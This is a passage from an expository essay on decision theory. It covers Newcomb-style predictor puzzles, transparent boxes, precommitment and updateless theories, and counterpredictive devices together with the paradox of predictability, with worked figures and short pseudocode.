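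He imagines that the chooser registers her decision with a button that switches a display between "1" and "2". She has ten hours. A bell rings when ten minutes are left, but after that she doesn't know exactly when the number will become final. If she is choosing between the two undominated plans by CDT, she has a reason to press the button whenever p drifts away from one half. So she keeps pressing it, and the display shows each number about half the time. The final number depends on exactly when she pressed, which depends on whether she was thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair.

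A predictor that sorts people into categories has no access to such details. If the forecast and her final choice are independent, the chance that they match is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is one half, R is also one half for any q. But she would bet "right" only if R were above three quarters. So the predictor can't have its advertised record with people who reason like this, and they can't have good evidence that it does. Neal also finds that money in the transparent box would help only if there were at least $50. With more than that, betting "right" after taking both boxes is no longer a dominated plan, and the chooser no longer wavers.

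He concludes that only a predictor that simulated her thoughts in detail could realise the problem, even with an accuracy of just 0.8. In Newcomb's original problem, a questionnaire could be enough to reach that accuracy. With a simulation, CDT gives a stable answer. Suppose that she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and expects her counterpart to take one box and bet "right". If she does the same, the original gets $125. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would get $175 if she is the original, but if she is the simulation it would empty the box and make the original lose the bet, for a loss of $75, so the average is $50. Taking one box and betting "right" is the only plan that is still best when she expects her counterpart to follow it too, so CDT and EDT both recommend it.

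Neal's argument works against choosers who pick a whole plan by CDT. It is weaker against those who think ahead to the bet, because they settle on a choice, and a category predictor might do well with them. Neal doubts that a careful person would let her first impression of the forecast decide her choice, but he doesn't pursue the point. Ahmed's complaint was mainly about these choosers, so it holds up better than Neal suggests. A tired waverer might also fall back on some habit, such as leaving the display on whichever number it showed first. The predictor could learn that habit from its records, and she couldn't outguess the forecast as long as she didn't know about the habit.

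### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, present a simpler problem of this kind. The chooser can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put all the money in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

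CDT never recommends the envelope. Whatever the chooser thinks the Frustrater did, her expected values for boxes A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. But if the Frustrater is right nine times in ten about people who take a box, those people get no more than $10 on average. Spencer and Wells think a rational person takes the envelope.

Spencer and Wells are nevertheless two-boxers. They think a quantity can guide a choice only if the chooser has what they call stable access to it, meaning that she can know that an option has the highest value, and still know this on the assumption that she takes it. In Newcomb's problem, someone who expects to take both boxes still knows that this option has the highest value under CDT. But someone who expects to take box A from the Frustrater thinks the money is in B, so she no longer thinks A has the highest value. Spencer and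 Wells add that two-boxers can't give their usual reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" here, which is that the people who did better were offered more. The Frustrater's boxes hold $100 for everybody, including the people who do better by taking the envelope.

In one variant, the chooser presses one of two buttons, one for an empty box and one for a box with $100. She earns an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor has tried to put the money behind the button she won't press, and it is right 90 per cent of the time about right-handed presses but only half the time about left-handed ones. Whichever button she presses, using her right hand earns her $5 more, since her choice of hand can't move the money. Yet people who use their right hand average $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells recommend the left hand, and so reject the principle, which most two-boxers rely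 on, that one should never choose a causally dominated option.

Neal's doubts about the insurance problem seem to apply here too. A follower of CDT will waver between A and B, and if the Frustrater can't foresee where she stops, she gets $50 on average, more than people who take the envelope. So the Frustrater needs either a detailed simulation or choosers who don't waver. But Spencer and Wells also give an example without a predictor. A commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, and because commuters think alike, the one she picks will probably be the slow one. But if every commuter keeps changing their mind until the last moment, the traffic should divide fairly evenly, and she can no longer infer much about the others from her own choice.

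Solomon thinks that the appeal of the envelope has more to do with caution than with prediction. Some theories let a person give less weight to the chance of a better outcome than its probability warrants, for example by squaring the probability. Suppose that the chooser thinks it 50 per cent likely that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, and 25 per cent likely for each box. She then has a 0.75 chance of finding at least $50 in box A and a 0.25 chance of finding $100, so to her the box is worth

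0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

and she prefers the envelope. If she were sure that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, she would expect $50 in each box and would leave it behind, however cautious she was. Solomon accepts this. In his view, a causal theorist need only explain why taking the envelope can be reasonable, not why it should be compulsory.

It is harder to see how caution could help with the problem in Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*. A predictor has used a brain scan to find out which of two boxes the chooser will eventually take, and has put $1 million in the other. She can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. Under CDT, she turns down the $1,000, because at any moment she thinks one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding the million, but she expects the scan to have correctly predicted a choice made in five minutes.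 She predictably ends up $1,000 poorer for no gain.

### Choosing at random

Tossing a coin would help most of these people, provided that the predictor can't foresee how it lands. The man in Damascus would have an even chance of living. Tossing a coin to choose between the Frustrater's two boxes would yield $50 on average, whatever the forecast was. In the insurance problem, the forecast would be right only half the time, so betting "wrong" would be worth $25 on average. Spencer and Wells therefore have to assume that the chooser can't randomise, or that the Frustrater detects people who do and punishes them severely.

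The effect on a predictor's accuracy is easy to work out. If someone takes one box with probability q, the predictor does best to forecast whichever act is more likely, and it is then right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. For q = 0.8 this is 0.8, and for a fair coin it is 0.5. If it instead puts in the million with probability q, as Aaronson suggested, the contents match the act with probability

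q² + (1 − q)²

which is 0.68 for q = 0.8. Having more options helps the chooser further. Scriven, writing during the Cold War, imagined that the Soviet Union might bomb one of two American cities, and that the United States could defend only one of them well, with a 75 per cent chance of success. If the attacker picks a city at random, the defence works 37.5 per cent of the time. With five possible targets this falls to 15 per cent.

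Randomising also changes what accuracy means. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for someone with q = 0.8 is right every time she takes one box and wrong every time she takes both, so it can't have the same accuracy for both acts. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for people who randomise, which requires only that the forecast be right with probability R before they know how the coin has landed.

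Nozick avoids these difficulties with a rule that the opaque box is left empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal finds the rule unmotivated, because people often randomise in games and nobody would take seriously a version that left the box empty for anyone who used logarithms. The rule does little harm in the original problem, since a chooser gains nothing by tossing a coin unless the predictor takes a majority vote among several simulations of her.

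The rule is also hard to apply, because people can randomise in their heads. Someone might decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the result until she does the sum, but a predictor with a phone book can work it out in advance. The woman with the button never decided to randomise. She followed CDT one step at a time, and the payoffs made her choice random. If a predictor treated her as a coin-tosser and left the box empty, it would penalise her for using one of the theories the problem is supposed to test.

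## Boxes whose contents can be seen before the choice

Scriven's chooser has to work out a hidden forecast before she can defy it. If both of Newcomb's boxes are made of glass, she only has to look. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described an early version, in which the subject first takes whatever is in the opaque box, learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Gary Drescher made both boxes transparent in the 2006 book *Good and Real*, and writers now usually call the puzzle the transparent Newcomb problem. (Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, warns that Derek Parfit and some other philosophers use "transparent" for something else, a person whose choices others can predict.)

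Someone who sees the box's contents before choosing learns the forecast, so the forecast can help cause the choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent this by adding an arrow from the forecast to the choice in the causal diagram. There is still no arrow from the choice to the forecast.

Neal excludes boxes with visible contents from Newcomb's problem, because his choosers know everything about the set-up except the forecast. Visible contents also completely violate his condition on private knowledge, because someone looking at a full box knows that the forecast is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, whatever the predictor's record.

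### Four policies

A chooser who will see the contents needs a policy, which says what she does if the million is there and if it isn't. If she never randomises, there are four possible policies. The last column of the table lists the self-consistent forecasts for each policy when the predictor fills the box by Newcomb's original rule. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still true after she has seen the contents it leads to.

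| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one box | one box | "one box" |
| Always two-box | both boxes | both boxes | "both boxes" |
| Conformist | one box | both boxes | either |
| Contrarian | both boxes | one box | none |

Even a perfectly accurate predictor could give a conformist either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the description of the problem doesn't say which.

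MacDermott and colleagues point out that a contrarian falsifies even the claim that the predictor is right in 99 per cent of cases. Contrarians are a difficulty for prediction in general, but they also threaten this puzzle, because nobody can promise every possible chooser an accurate predictor. The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with them by stipulating that choosers can't follow contrarian policies, while Drescher changed the predictor's task.

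### A rule the predictor can always follow

Drescher's predictor fills the box if and only if the chooser would take one box on seeing it full. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he described a predictor that simulates the chooser on the tentative assumption that she sees a million dollars, and puts in a real million only if the simulated chooser then leaves the $1,000. When the chooser is a program, the whole arrangement takes a few lines:

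```
function world():
    if chooser("full") is "one box":  contents = "full"
    else:                             contents = "empty"

    act = chooser(contents)
    return payoff(act, contents)
```

Under Drescher's rule, the prediction procedure always finishes, because the predictor only has to work out r("one box"), which every policy specifies. It does this by running the chooser once with the input "full". The chooser then acts on the actual contents. Under the simpler rule, the contents and the act would each depend on the other, so the predictor would have to find a self-consistent forecast, which may not exist.

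According to Drescher, the opaque box prevents this kind of circle in Newcomb's original problem. The chooser can't learn the result of the simulation, so the simulation doesn't have to predict its own outcome. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more generally that in a well-defined problem, the forecast should depend on the chooser's decision rule and not on her decision.

The details of the rule matter, however. These are the winnings if the predictor never makes a mistake:

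| Policy | Filled if she would one-box on seeing it full | Filled if she would one-box on seeing it empty | Filled if she would one-box in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Under Drescher's rule, shown in the first column of winnings, the contrarian wins the least of the four, although she was the one who could defeat the simpler rule. If the prediction is instead about what she would do on seeing an empty box, she wins the most. Under the strictest rule, in the last column, a one-boxer whose predictor errs sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 as her policy requires, and wins nothing.

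A conditional forecast is also harder to check, because if the predictor leaves the box empty, nobody finds out what the chooser would have done with a full one. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopaedia-style article, says that the predictor's record rests only on the people who saw a full box, all of whom took one box. But a predictor that filled the box only for the most obvious one-boxers would have the same perfect record, so the chooser needs some other reason to believe that it is also right about the people who get an empty box.

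### Why CDT and EDT agree

Suppose that the box is full. CDT gives

E(V | do(both boxes), full) = $1,001,000

E(V | do(one box), full) = $1,000,000

and EDT gives the same figures. The chooser can already see the contents, so leaving the $1,000 is no longer good news about them. Both theories recommend taking both boxes, and they do so when the box is empty too.

Most people would probably say to take both boxes here. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius, a philosopher of physics and decision theory, called those who take only one "insane". Someone who leaves $1,000 on the table beside a million that is plainly hers seems to be giving up money for nothing.

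Yet people who reason this way rarely see a full box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about what choosers would do on seeing one, someone who always takes both boxes can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

while a conformist can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

MacDermott and colleagues give the same two totals. The conformist does better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy R is above about 0.50025. This threshold is slightly lower than the original problem's 0.5005 because a conformist still gets the $1,000 when the predictor misjudges them.

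Greene uses these results against EDT. Its followers ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich, but if the boxes were glass, both sides would be poor, and someone with a third theory could ask them both the same question. The best reply open to both sides is the one two-boxers have always given. David Lewis wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers were never given a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". This is easy to believe when the boxes are glass, because the typical two-boxer can see that there is only $1,000 in the room, and she takes all of it. But if followers of EDT give this reply, it is hard for them to reject it when followers of CDT give it about an opaque box.

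### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Many people who would take both boxes have the opposite intuition here, that she should pay once she is in the city.

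Paying has no further benefits for her, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. So followers of CDT and followers of EDT would both refuse. If they can foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) matches the two stories step by step. Standing in front of two full boxes corresponds to having reached the city, and the predictor, like the driver, has already acted on what it expected the chooser to do at that point. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the box story draws attention to the money left in the box, and the driver story to death. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

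That last point may account for most of the difference. A person who cares about keeping promises gets something she values by paying the $1,000. The hitchhiker also hears the offer before the driver judges her, so she can decide to pay while her decision can still affect what the driver does. To match a chooser who first hears of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, she would have to be unconscious in the desert, then wake up in the city and learn that a machine had scanned her brain and rescued her because it predicted she would pay. She would have made no promise, and the machine couldn't appreciate her gratitude. Intuitions about paying are probably weaker in this version, so the original story gives one-boxers less support than it first seems to.

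### Choosing what one would have committed to

Precommitment provides another argument for taking one box, besides the hitchhiker case. Before the predictor has examined them, followers of CDT and EDT would both gladly bind themselves to take only one box even when both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. The predictor responds to what an agent would do, so an agent who would take one box anyway gains nothing by paying to bind herself.

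They also argue from the value of information. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because she would take one box if she couldn't see the contents and both if she could. At 99 per cent accuracy she would expect $990,000 with the blindfold and $11,000 without it, so she should pay up to $979,000 for it, provided the predictor takes the blindfold into account. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay for it after the predictor has filled the box, since she would take both boxes with or without it.

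Greene connects this with Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's principle that people should choose now what they know they would choose with full information. Neal and Pollock used a similar idea to defend two-boxing. But a person who takes one box in both versions satisfies the principle just as well, because learning the contents wouldn't change her choice. Followers of EDT do violate it.

A theory that avoids the blindfold has to be updateless, like Wei Dai's, so that the chooser follows the policy that seemed best before she saw the contents. Cooper and colleagues say this earlier standpoint may be hypothetical, so she need not have actually thought about the boxes beforehand. According to MacDermott and colleagues, she has to change ordinary CDT or EDT in two ways, by evaluating decision rules instead of acts and by no longer conditioning on what she has observed. Evaluating rules isn't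 enough by itself, because if she conditions on the box being full, the rule "take both" still comes out $1,000 ahead.

Sorting decision theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and by whether they are updateless, gives six theories. In the transparent problem, the three updateless theories recommend taking one box and the other three recommend taking both. So taking one box here doesn't require FDT's unusual view of what depends on what. The predictor could examine the chooser's policy, which is an ordinary cause of the forecast. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) agrees that updateless versions of both CDT and EDT take one box.

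According to Arbital, however, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also recommends taking one box, even without updatelessness. Whether it does depends on what the chooser holds fixed when she imagines taking both boxes. If she holds fixed that the box is full, taking both gains her $1,000. If she lets the contents vary with her algorithm's output, she imagines an empty box, although she is looking at a full one.

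Drescher recommends the second kind of supposition. He accepts that the million is there and can't vanish, but maintains that if she were to take both boxes, contrary to fact, the million would not have been there. He admitted that he couldn't make a decisive case for this in a short talk. His approach resembles Dorr's way of supposing a different past, but a two-boxer will find it even less convincing than usual, because she can see the million she is asked to suppose absent.

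Greene attributes the disagreement to two different experiments. The first would test an act by comparing people who take both boxes with people who take one, while keeping the forecast the same. Those who take both would get $1,000 more. The second would test a decision theory by giving people different theories before the predictor examines them, then comparing their wealth. The one-boxers would end up much richer. Both comparisons are causal. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't explain why a chooser who already has her theory, and can see a million dollars, should care about the second experiment.

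### Binding oneself, and Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class followed evidential decision theory. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both were transparent. They were thinking about the benefits of committing themselves.

Like most two-boxers, Schwarz approves of binding oneself before the forecast, but he thinks that a person who has done so later takes one box as an automaton, carrying out a plan rather than deciding. On his view, a rational person might therefore end up taking one box, but could never rationally decide to.

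A chooser who hasn't heard of the problem would need to have bound herself to one-boxing in general. Schwarz doubts that this would benefit her, and gives a counterexample called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has worked out what the chooser would do in Newcomb's original problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge case, so those disposed to two-box in the original problem get $1,001,000 and those disposed to one-box get $1,000.

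How good the general commitment is then depends on which predictor she is likelier to meet. Let x be the chance that she will meet Newcomb's predictor and 1 − x the chance that she will meet the demon, and suppose that neither makes mistakes. A disposition to take one box is better on average if

x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 > x × $1,000 + (1 − x) × $1,001,000

which requires x to be above about 0.50025. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that x is high in real life, because people often give power or trust to those they judge to be reliable, while hardly anyone rewards people for being disposed to abuse it. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so many of these everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

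The demon might seem unfair because it rewards choosers according to what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since both predictors reward a disposition. But they differ in at least one way, because the demon wasn't forecasting any act the chooser could perform in front of its boxes. The example refutes the claim that one-boxers do better whatever predictors there are, but it doesn't affect the advice to someone who knows which predictor is about to examine her.

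### Whoever sees the full box may be a simulation

Drescher's description of the predictor gives CDT another way to reach one-boxing. His predictor shows the simulated chooser a full box before there is any real million. If that simulation is conscious, someone who sees a million dollars can't be sure that the money is real.

The argument has the same premises as the one for opaque boxes, including that she wants the original to be rich. Suppose first that she expects to take one box. The simulation and the original then both see a full box, and she might be either. If she is the simulation, taking one box gives the original $1,000,000, while taking both would leave the original with an empty box and $1,000. If she is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. With s as her credence that she is the simulation,

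U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × $999,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

This is positive if s is above 0.001, and at even odds it is $499,000.

If she firmly intends to take both boxes, a simulation of her still sees a full box, but the original nearly always sees an empty one. If the simulation is right 99 per cent of the time, and she thinks before looking that she is equally likely to be either, seeing a full box raises her credence that she is the simulation to 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. CDT then gives her a very strong reason to abandon her intention, which it would not do if she intended to take only one box.

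But if she sees an empty box, she knows she is the original, because the predictor simulates only the full-box case. She therefore takes both boxes. This is the conformist policy, which updateless theories also recommend, and she reaches it without giving up CDT. The same reasoning does not help with a predictor that uses a questionnaire or a driver who reads faces.

### Contents that contradict a firm intention

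With a perfect predictor, the transparent problem can look incoherent, because a convinced two-boxer will never see a full box, so the predictor has to find out what she would do in a situation that can't arise. The blog post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes an attempt to avoid such trouble by having the chooser forget that she has seen the box full. Its author came to think this was a poor way to frame the problem.

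The program above doesn't need anyone to forget anything. A function has a definite output for the input "full" even if it never receives that input. For a human chooser, the predictor needs facts about how her brain would respond to the sight of a million dollars, and it can get those from physics whether or not she ever sees the money. So the problem is coherent under Drescher's rule. It stops making sense if we also stipulate that the predictor is infallible and that a person who will certainly take both boxes is now looking at a full one.

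With a fallible predictor, this can happen. Suppose that before looking she gave probability t to being someone who would take both boxes from a full pair, and that the predictor is right about both kinds of people with probability R. On seeing a full box she should think

P(she would take both | full) = t(1 − R) / [t(1 − R) + (1 − t)R]

If t and R are both 0.99, the answer is exactly one half. She was 99 per cent sure of her intention, but an equally reliable predictor forecast the opposite, so she should think it as likely as not that she will change her mind. If R is 0.999 instead, her confidence in her intention falls to about 9 per cent.

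An ordinary follower of CDT or EDT treats this as information about herself, not as a reason to act. She can still take both boxes, and if she does, she learns that the predictor was wrong. Arbital's article gives the predictor a good but not perfect record, a couple of dozen correct forecasts, so that she can draw this conclusion without doubting what she sees. If she were certain of both her intention and the predictor, the formula would give 0/0, and she would have to give up one of those certainties or conclude that she is in a simulation.

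A firm one-boxer who sees an empty box is in the opposite position. The article suggests that the indignant people with empty boxes were probably wrong about what they would have done if the box had been full. If one of them was 99 per cent sure that she would have taken only that box, and the predictor was 99 per cent accurate, the chance that she was wrong is again one half. Under Drescher's rule she may as well take the $1,000, because the predictor forecast what she would do with a full box, and taking the money when the box is empty has no bearing on that forecast.

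The chooser can also learn about things other than herself by seeing the contents. Arbital's article describes a chooser who has until the end of the day to decide. She resolves to take one box only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, closes higher than it opened. If she sees a full box, the predictor must have expected the index to rise, so she can borrow money, bet on a rise, and perhaps make far more than a million. This works only if the predictor can foresee the stock market. A predictor that knew only about her brain would have to guess whether the index would rise, so a full box would not be evidence that it would.

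## A device that does the opposite of any forecast it is given

A contrarian in front of Newcomb's glass boxes leaves even a perfect predictor without a true forecast, though it is hard to see why anyone would behave that way with a million dollars at stake. A machine needs no reason. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other. Philosophers call such a mechanism a counterpredictive device. A hobbyist could build one, and a programmer needs only three lines:

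```
function box(forecast):
    if forecast is "green":  return "red"
    else:                    return "green"
```

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole future from them. Suppose that such an intelligence is a physical part of a deterministic universe and has to announce its forecast to the box. The intelligence has all the facts that determine which light will flash, so it seems that its forecast must be right. But the box does the opposite of whatever forecast it is given, so the forecast must be wrong. This contradiction is known as the paradox of predictability.

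Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits what a predictor inside the world can forecast. Scriven introduced his chooser, who works out the forecast for herself, in 1965. In 1970 P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans pointed out that a computer could easily be a contrarian, so the effect doesn't depend on anything special about human beings. Philosophers then mostly lost interest until Rummens and Cuypers revived the subject.

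### Why no announcement is true

Rummens and Cuypers assume a predictor that can measure the world with infinite precision and finish any calculation in time. No physical predictor could do this, but the assumption lets them prove something stronger than the usual results about the limits of prediction. Those results take a particular predictor and find an event that is too hard for it to forecast, whereas Rummens and Cuypers describe a single event that no predictor can forecast, however powerful.

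As before, the printed forecast P is correct if it equals the act A. But the device receives P and does the opposite, so A = not-P. Putting the two together gives

P = not-P

which has no solution.

Rummens and Cuypers give an example in which the predictor has every relevant fact about the device but still can't print a correct forecast. Suppose that the predictor prints "green" by default when it can't find a solution. The light will then be red. Anyone who knows how the two machines work can foresee this, and the predictor can compute it too. But printing "red" would make the light green. The predictor could store "red" in a private record just before printing "green", and the record would be correct. An onlooker who read the printed forecast and silently reversed it would be right every time.

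Rummens and Cuypers explain why an external predictor escapes this difficulty by counting equations. Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe. The laws then fix both the printed forecast and the act:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

The external predictor makes a separate forecast, P\*, which is correct if P\* = A. This condition adds a third equation and a third unknown, so there is always a solution. The embedded predictor's forecast is correct if P = A, which adds a third equation but no new unknown. The first two equations already determine P and A, so the forecast might be correct, but determinism doesn't guarantee it.

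In their view, the paradox arises because the forecast is part of the causal chain it describes. But a private note in the notebook is just as physical as a printed forecast and can still be true, so a forecast can make itself false only if it affects the act.

Almost everything in the universe affects everything else a little, since gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. An astronomer's calculations must therefore affect Jupiter, but so slightly that she can ignore the effect when forecasting the planet's position. To remove the effect entirely, she would need a barrier that let information about the planet reach her but let no influence back. Popper called this a "one-way membrane", and none could exist inside the universe.

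### Which forecasts the box rules out

The derivation excludes very little. A predictor can't give a working contrarian device a true forecast of its own act, in a form that the device registers and in time for it to respond. If any of these conditions fails, a true forecast may be possible:

| Set-up | Forecasts that would be true |
|---|---|
| The box receives the forecast and reverses it | none |
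| The box receives nothing, and flashes green when it has no input | "green" |
| A faulty box flashes red whatever it receives | "red" |
| A rewired box flashes whichever colour it receives | "green" or "red" |

Determinism holds in every row, and most people who face Newcomb's boxes are unlike the device in the first one.

Rummens and Cuypers think that devices like the one in the last row are exceptional and that most situations in which an act depends on its own forecast have no solution. They discuss Alvin Goldman's "book of life", which tells a person's whole story correctly even though that person reads it. They grant that such a book could exist, but only if every reaction to every page happened to fit the text. This seems right for a complete biography, but it doesn't follow that true revealed forecasts of single acts are rare, because a person has only one chance to defy such a forecast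 and often doesn't want to.

### Time loops and light cones

Ismael compares the paradox to a loop in time. Her example, from the philosopher of physics John Earman, is a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. A sensor on the rocket turns on a safety switch if it detects the returning probe, and the rocket fires the probe unless the switch is on. So it seems to fire the probe if and only if it doesn't. The box and Laplace's intelligence form a similar loop. In a deterministic universe, complete information about an earlier moment is information about the future, and the announcement gives it to a machine that will prevent that future. Sayan and Çağatay also argue that infallible foreknowledge raises the same sort of problem as time travel, even if nobody travels in time.

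In stories about time travel, accidents usually prevent the contradiction. A man goes back to kill his grandfather, and his gun jams or he slips. A similar accident, such as a loose wire or an arithmetic error, would have to happen whenever Laplace's intelligence gave the box a forecast. Ismael accepts that real loops in time would restrict how the world could begin, so that something always went wrong. But it would be surprising to need such restrictions in an ordinary deterministic universe, where the laws seem to let people put any two possible machines side by side. She concludes that one of the two machines is impossible, and that it must be the intelligence, which she calls a natural oracle, because the box is clearly possible.

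She argues that no part of the world could have the information the oracle needs. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because one could always add another body whose pull would change the result. The oracle would also have to know that its list was complete, and it can't learn this by adding more items.

In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so only events in the box's past light cone can affect its flash. Suppose that the predictor sits beside the box and announces its forecast one second before the flash. An hour before the announcement, everything that could influence the announcement lay within one light-hour, and everything that could influence the flash lay within one light-hour and one light-second. A shell of space 300,000 km thick lies between these two distances, and a burst of radiation from this shell could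 hit the box after the announcement and before the flash. The predictor can't take the burst into account, because no signal from the shell could reach it before the announcement. Choosing an earlier moment doesn't help, because the shell is just as thick and further away.

Ismael says that information about the total state of the world is information from the future, available only once the flash occurs. She doesn't regard the lack of it beforehand as mere ignorance of something that has already happened, because according to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the order of events too far apart for light to connect them. Some would place any given event in the shell before the announcement, and others after it.

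The argument does show that determinism doesn't make a perfect embedded predictor possible. This helps with the question that Rummens and Cuypers started from, but it doesn't explain why the forecast fails every time, since distant radiation hardly ever disturbs a box on a table. Ismael herself says that the device is easy to forecast when someone else supplies its input. Her second explanation for the failure is that every route by which the predictor could calculate the flash passes through its own announcement, so it would first have to predict what it will predict. This part of her account is close to Rummens and Cuypers's, and it would apply even to a predictor with complete information.

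### Guessing the state of the world

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, raises a different objection to the light-cone argument. The predictor doesn't need to know the total state of the world, because it could gather a great deal of information and guess that nothing is missing. If the guess and the calculation are both right, the forecast ought to be true, but the box will still falsify it. Limits on what a predictor can know don't explain why the forecast fails even when the guess is right.

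Dorst also doubts that the total state of every possible universe would be hidden from its inhabitants. He imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either occupied or empty, in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could travel around it and eventually work out the complete state at some past moment.

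He prefers Ismael's earlier explanation, from *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of the book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016). It depends on Humeanism, the view that a law of nature is a pattern in everything that ever happens. David Lewis developed the best-known version, in which the laws are the summary of the world's whole history that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Other philosophers think laws exist in their own right and produce or constrain what happens next.

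If laws are summaries of history, the box's response is part of what they summarise. Dorst compares this to a melody. A listener may recognise a tune from its first four notes, but the later notes help make it that tune. Suppose someone has to guess the melody by playing a note on the same piano. The rules linking guesses to notes can be chosen so that every guess changes the melody and is therefore wrong. Similarly, the box makes history differ from whatever summary the predictor used for its forecast. So if the predictor had the right initial state and calculated correctly, it must have been wrong about the laws.

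Dorst thinks the failure is a mystery if laws govern. He imagines that someone finds a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will ever happen. She reads which light will come on and gives the box that forecast. The box does the opposite, so she must have misread the tablet, however many times she checked it.

Dorst's solution also requires a theory of time on which future events aren't yet real, because if the future already existed, the summary of history would too, and someone could guess it correctly by luck. He admits that such theories of time seem to conflict with relativity. He adds that only some of the laws have to be summaries, as long as the others don't determine what the box does.

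### Where the calculation stops

Another explanation of the failed guess requires giving up less. Dorst assumes that a predictor with the right laws and the right state could work out the colour and then announce it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2023) describes in detail what would happen if the predictor tried.

He replaces the lights with a row of dominoes and a heavy block. The block fits into either of two slots near the last domino. In one slot it props the domino up, and in the other it leaves the domino free to fall. The predictor has to show its forecast by placing the block, but the rules label the slots the wrong way round. To forecast that the domino will fall, the predictor must put the block in the slot where it props the domino up.

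Syrakos then puts the dominoes in a sealed room with a computer that controls a mechanical arm. The computer simulates every molecule in the room, including its own, and is supposed to move the block according to its forecast. It could use three methods.

- It could simulate the room moment by moment. When the simulation reaches the time at which the arm moves, the computer needs its own forecast to know where the block goes, and it hasn't made one yet.
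- It could assume an answer and correct it. If it assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the arm will prop the domino up. If it then assumes that the domino will stand, it calculates a fall, and the answers alternate forever.
- It could solve for all the moments at once, but the equations have no solution that also satisfies the rule about the slots.

None of these failures involves a mistake about the laws or the initial state. A predictor might have guessed both correctly and still be unable to produce a forecast to announce. If its designers have given it a default answer, it may work out what the default will cause, as in Rummens and Cuypers's example, but the default it announces differs from the result it worked out. Dorst infers that the guess must have been wrong, but this follows only if the predictor can also complete the calculation and announce the result.

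The same reply applies to a story Dorst uses to make the failure seem stranger. Avi has guessed the laws and the past state of the world. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies a counterpredictive device will do, and then feed the result into the device. Dorst says Avi should lose confidence in her guess as soon as she hears of the plan, although the plan has no obvious connection with the facts she guessed. But Trey can't calculate what the device will do without knowing which colour he will feed into it, and that colour is the result he is trying to calculate. So Avi has good reason to expect the plan to fail, and hearing of it gives her no new reason to doubt her guess.

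The stone tablet is harder to dismiss, because nobody has to calculate anything. But the tablet names a colour in plain English, which a law of motion doesn't do, so it is more like a message from the future. If the reader will pass the message on accurately to a working box, God can't write a true sentence about the light, just as no predictor can print one. If a true tablet exists, someone will misread it or lie about it, or the box will fail. That may be strange, but the strangeness comes from the tablet and has little to do with whether laws govern events or summarise them.

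### The halting problem

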